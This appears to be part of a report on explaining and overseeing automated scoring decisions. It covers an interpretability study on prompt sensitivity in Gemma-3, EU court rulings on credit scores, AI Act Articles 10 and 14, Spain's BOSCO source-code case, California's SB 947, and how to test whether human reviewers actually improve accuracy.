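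Internal tools can also fail to identify what caused a decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a model's response and asked it to predict, without running the changed prompt, whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b".

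Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions. Their outputs usually described both the detail in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6 percent of the cases where a change affected the behaviour came with an explicit statement that the detail caused it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model could make the change and see what happens. A recruiter who suspects that a name affected a recommendation would need to submit the same CV many times under different names, which a screen showing one applicant and a paragraph of reasons doesn't allow.

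## What the law requires reviewers and affected people to know

Recruiters and applicants who can't test a system may still have a legal right to information about it. In the European Union, much of this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

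Two court cases about credit scores have made it harder for a company to avoid both rules by having an employee sign off on each decision. They have also clarified what the company must explain.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong.

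SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be a "decision" under Article 22. The German court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. A score that plays such a "determining role" significantly affects the person, even though a bank formally decides. As Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes, this was the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22.

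The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The judgment sets no percentage of refusals above which a score plays a determining role. The score probably plays that role if a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with insufficient scores, but this is much less clear if it refuses 650. An applicant can't tell from her own refusal how often the bank refuses people with insufficient scores, so she may need the bank's overall figures to show that Article 22 applies.

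A high refusal rate also doesn't show that employees approve refusals without thinking, because they may read every file carefully and agree with the score. The court looked at the score's effect on the outcome and did not ask how much care the bank's employees took.

### Dun & Bradstreet: a refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

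According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough by giving CK a score and telling her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK then took the council to court.

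The Vienna court suspected that the explanation she had received was false. The agency had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
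- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different answers received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation matched what the agency did. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

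### What the agency had to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the description must be concise and easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The company owes this explanation even if its system is complex.

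The court derived these requirements from the purpose of the explanation. Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

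The applicant who scored 44 when she needed 50 shows how this could work. Suppose her lender's formula is

**score = 73.25 − 0.25 × *u* − 8 × *r***

where *u* is the percentage of her available credit in use and *r* is 1 if she has applied for another card in the past six months and 0 if she hasn't. The 73.25 includes the points for her other facts. She has used 85 percent of her credit and applied for a card two months ago, so her score is 73.25 − 21.25 − 8 = 44.

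To gain the missing 6 points, she would have to use 6/0.25 = 24 percentage points less of her credit. The lender could tell her that she would have been approved if she had used no more than 61 percent of it, or if she had not recently applied for another card. She could understand that without algebra, and if she had never applied for another card, she would know what to dispute.

This kind of answer resembles a small amount of black-box access, except that the company chooses which questions to answer. With six facts, it could change any of 63 combinations. It might tell her about credit use and leave out her address. CK's data apparently included her sex, so an answer about how a different sex would have affected the score could have been direct evidence of unequal treatment. But changing only the recorded sex would not show the effect of proxies for sex.

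The answer also concerns only one person. The invented bank could give a true and useful explanation to every reliable borrower its model would have refused, and none of these explanations would reveal the gap between the two groups.

The judgment did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum for everyone. The court said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the actual credit profile if the agency had not provided it. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had shown her.

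### How the court weighs trade secrets

The Court of Justice held that if a company considers part of an explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert asked for.

Under the GDPR, trade secrets can limit what a person learns but should not lead to a refusal to provide any information. The authority or court must weigh the interests in each case, and the result may be full or partial disclosure. The ruling therefore also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret.

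This procedure addresses a problem left unsolved in *Loomis*, where neither the defendant nor the judges knew how COMPAS weighed its factors. A judge who has the formula and the person's data can recalculate the score, with an expert's help if necessary. The person may still have to trust the judge's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

Getting an adequate explanation can also take a long time, and few people would persist for years over a €10 phone contract, as the claimant did here. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found the explanation inadequate, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

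Both judgments concern decisions that count as automated. If a bank shows that its employees really make the decisions and treat the score as only one consideration, its customers may lose the stronger right to an explanation that Article 22 triggers. Better human review could therefore leave an applicant with less information. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including decisions that a person makes.

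### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The GDPR rulings are about what affected people can find out. Article 14 of the AI Act is about the people who oversee a high-risk system. It requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

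- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

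The first item could require a vendor to tell a bank how often its model wrongly flags reliable borrowers in each group, since a high error rate for one group is a limitation of the model. But Article 14 doesn't mention group error rates, and a vendor might argue that a general accuracy figure is enough. An employee who receives only the general figure can't tell from it that error rates differ between groups, however well they understand the figure.

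The clause on automation bias requires awareness, which is a low standard. In the European hiring and lending experiment, the researchers told professionals that the system could lead them to discriminate, but its advice still influenced them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects system design and context of use as causes of automation bias. It also considers an awareness requirement hard to enforce.

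Employers and banks have some duties of their own as deployers. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. An insurer that let employees override a system but penalised them for doing so could struggle to show that they had real authority.

### The data duties in Article 10

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and people the system is intended for. Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

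These rules would have been relevant to both Dutch welfare models, because neither city's training data represented the people its model scored. Article 10 also requires developers to consider what their data are supposed to measure. Doing so could expose a mistake that no check for missing or incorrect records would find, such as treating every arrest as a crime or every repaid benefit as fraud, but even good data can't guarantee a fair model.

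Checking for bias often requires sensitive information such as ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. A bank that bought its model could therefore use data on its customers' ethnicity to check the model for bias, but only where strictly necessary.

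### When the AI Act's rules take effect

The same regulation postponed Articles 10 and 14, partly because technical standards were late. The articles now apply to AI used in employment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

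Many systems will have even longer to comply, or may never have to. The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it indefinitely without meeting Article 14, unless the model's design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not the design changes.

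### Spain: access to the program itself

Spain's Supreme Court took a different approach in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, had received accounts of problems with BOSCO, including one from a woman whose application the program had automatically discarded, according to the free-software campaign group FSFE (2026). Civio asked for the source code in 2018 to check these accounts.

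Spain's transparency council refused access to the source code, citing intellectual property and the protection of personal data, and the National Court later refused it too. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the judges relied on a government report warning that people who knew the code could attack the system, mine cryptocurrency and reach the tax agency's data.

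The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed this on 11 September 2025. Its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) orders access to the source code after weighing the competing interests, and treats access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public authorities. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) interprets the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. Because the court weighed the interests in this case, another authority could still argue that its own security risks are greater.

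Source code is especially useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies eligibility rules set by law. Suppose the law grants a discount to every large family, but a program checks income first and rejects anyone whose income is missing. A programmer could find the mistake by comparing the code with the law. Someone who could only test the program would find it only if they thought to submit an application for a large family with no recorded income.

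For a model that learned its rule from data, as Rotterdam's did, the code may reveal much less than the model file.

The Spanish and Austrian cases also help different people. In the Austrian case, CK was entitled to an explanation she could understand, but the Court of Justice did not give her a right to the whole algorithm. In the Spanish case, Civio won access to the code. Most applicants couldn't read it, but an expert could use it to find a mistake affecting thousands of them.

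### California: a person must corroborate a dismissal

California's SB 947 covers dismissals and discipline, but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in October 2025 because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The final text of *SB 947*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

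The reviewer may use independent evidence, such as the employee's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker for 40 late deliveries. A reviewer could open the 40 records, see that each is marked late and corroborate the recommendation. If the scanner's clock was wrong, all 40 records would be wrong. Allegheny's call screeners, by contrast, could respond to faulty scores because they had the call and the county's original records.

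When state senator Jerry McNerney introduced the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, his office said it would require "independent verification" (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*). The final law doesn't require the evidence to be independent.

Employees must receive a notice saying that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must also give a contact for more information, but it doesn't have to include the score or the reasons for it. Two employees dismissed for different reasons could therefore receive almost identical notices.

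Employees can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data. Earlier versions of the bill would have given them a copy of the most recent 12 months of data, as the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. With a copy, the warehouse worker could have compared each delivery time with other records, which a description such as "delivery times from March to May" would not allow. Earlier versions would also have let employees sue for damages, but in the final version the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and other possible remedies.

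One provision does favour employees, because it puts the burden of proof on the employer, who has the records. In enforcement proceedings, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and officials may disagree about when it applies.

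### The UK test of meaningful involvement

UK law focuses more directly on what the reviewer does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The 2026 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, covers what makes human involvement meaningful.

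Under the revised guidelines on the GDPR that EU regulators issued in 2018, reviewers need the authority and competence to change a decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if employees routinely apply a score without any real influence on the result.

These tests can give a different answer from the one in SCHUFA. Suppose a bank's employees examine every file, have full authority and refuse 98 percent of applicants with low scores. Their involvement could be meaningful, but the score could still play a determining role.

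The table compares the main rules and rulings.

| | Who gets information | What they get | What a reviewer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the two rulings | The affected person | An explanation of how the company used their data | Reconsider certain automated decisions on request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | What they need to understand and monitor the system | Monitor it, and override or stop it if necessary | Applies to credit and employment systems from 2 December 2027 |
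| BOSCO ruling | The newsroom that asked | The source code | Nothing | Final judgment in September 2025 |
| California's SB 947 | The disciplined or dismissed employee | A notice and, on request, a description of their data | Corroborate the output | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

None of the four expressly requires anyone to give the reviewer or the affected person results by group.

### Ben Green's objection

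Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that rules like these protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on abilities people don't have. The evidence suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and at correcting its biases.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. A government that might hesitate to let an unreliable model decide who gets a benefit can add a reviewer, adopt the same model, and say that a person is in charge. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

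SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions, which shows how splitting the scoring and the decision between two companies can leave neither one responsible. The court ruled that the score itself was subject to Article 22, so the company that understands the score has legal duties.

The studies of reviewers only partly support Green's first argument. Professionals in the European experiment did little to correct a biased system, but teams of social workers who had outside information and full authority made better decisions with a score than without one. Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a reviewer but don't ensure that the reviewer has such information and authority.

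### Review as a way to contest a decision

Human review can also serve a purpose even if reviewers aren't good at spotting a model's mistakes. The GDPR gives people the right to have a person reconsider certain automated decisions, to present their view and to contest the result. The affected person can point out the problem, so the reviewer doesn't have to discover it alone. For example, a bank employee may have no reason to doubt a recorded credit application until the customer says she never made it.

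Review by an official who can correct the decision can help someone much sooner than access to the code. Civio needed seven years to win access to BOSCO's source code. An official with that power could have reopened the file of the woman whose application BOSCO had discarded, but this would not have corrected the program for the next applicant with the same problem.

A right to contest also makes it clearer who is responsible, because someone has to receive the complaint, consider it and give an answer that a court can examine. For this to work, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and the organisation has to remain responsible for the system. Otherwise the reviewer merely takes the blame, as Green fears.

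Letting people contest decisions can't replace checks on the whole system, because many people never complain. In the US inspector general's figures, most nursing-home denials were never appealed, although nearly all appeals succeeded. People are even less likely to contest discrimination they can't see in their own case.

### Requiring evidence that review works

Green still wants algorithms to be supervised, and proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

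*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how difficult it is to decide what counts as evidence of compliance with Article 14. An inspector could use a checklist, for example to confirm that reviewers have been trained and can override the system. A checklist is cheap, but a reviewer could meet every item and still accept nearly every wrong recommendation. Testing how reviewers perform is more informative, but it takes more time and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

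An inspector could test reviewers by giving them some recommendations that the inspector knows are wrong. Suppose reviewers get 200 closed cases with yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. They correct 12 of the wrong ones but also overturn 9 of the 180 right ones. Without review, 180 results would have been right. With review, 12 + 171 = 183 are right. If the reviewers had overturned 18 right recommendations instead of 9, only 174 results would have been right, fewer than without review.

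In general, review improves accuracy only if

***e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f***

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right ones that they overturn. With 10 percent of recommendations wrong and reviewers correcting 60 percent of those, they must overturn fewer than about 6.7 percent of the right ones. The more accurate the system, the harder this becomes. A high override rate is therefore not evidence of good review by itself.

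The test needs enough wrong recommendations to give a precise result. With only 20, a result of 60 percent could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 81 percent. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take about 92 wrong recommendations. To find out whether reviewers protect two groups equally well, the inspector would need about that many for each group, and more to detect a small difference.

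Using closed cases avoids harming anyone, but reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. The inspector could mix the test cases into the reviewers' ordinary work, as long as nobody acts on the results. The fault in Allegheny County's tool accidentally created such a test, with real families and reviewers who didn't know about it.

To find out whether people can contest a decision, an inspector would have to follow real complaints and count how many reached someone with the power to change the result and the time to read the file. A test with planted errors doesn't show this.
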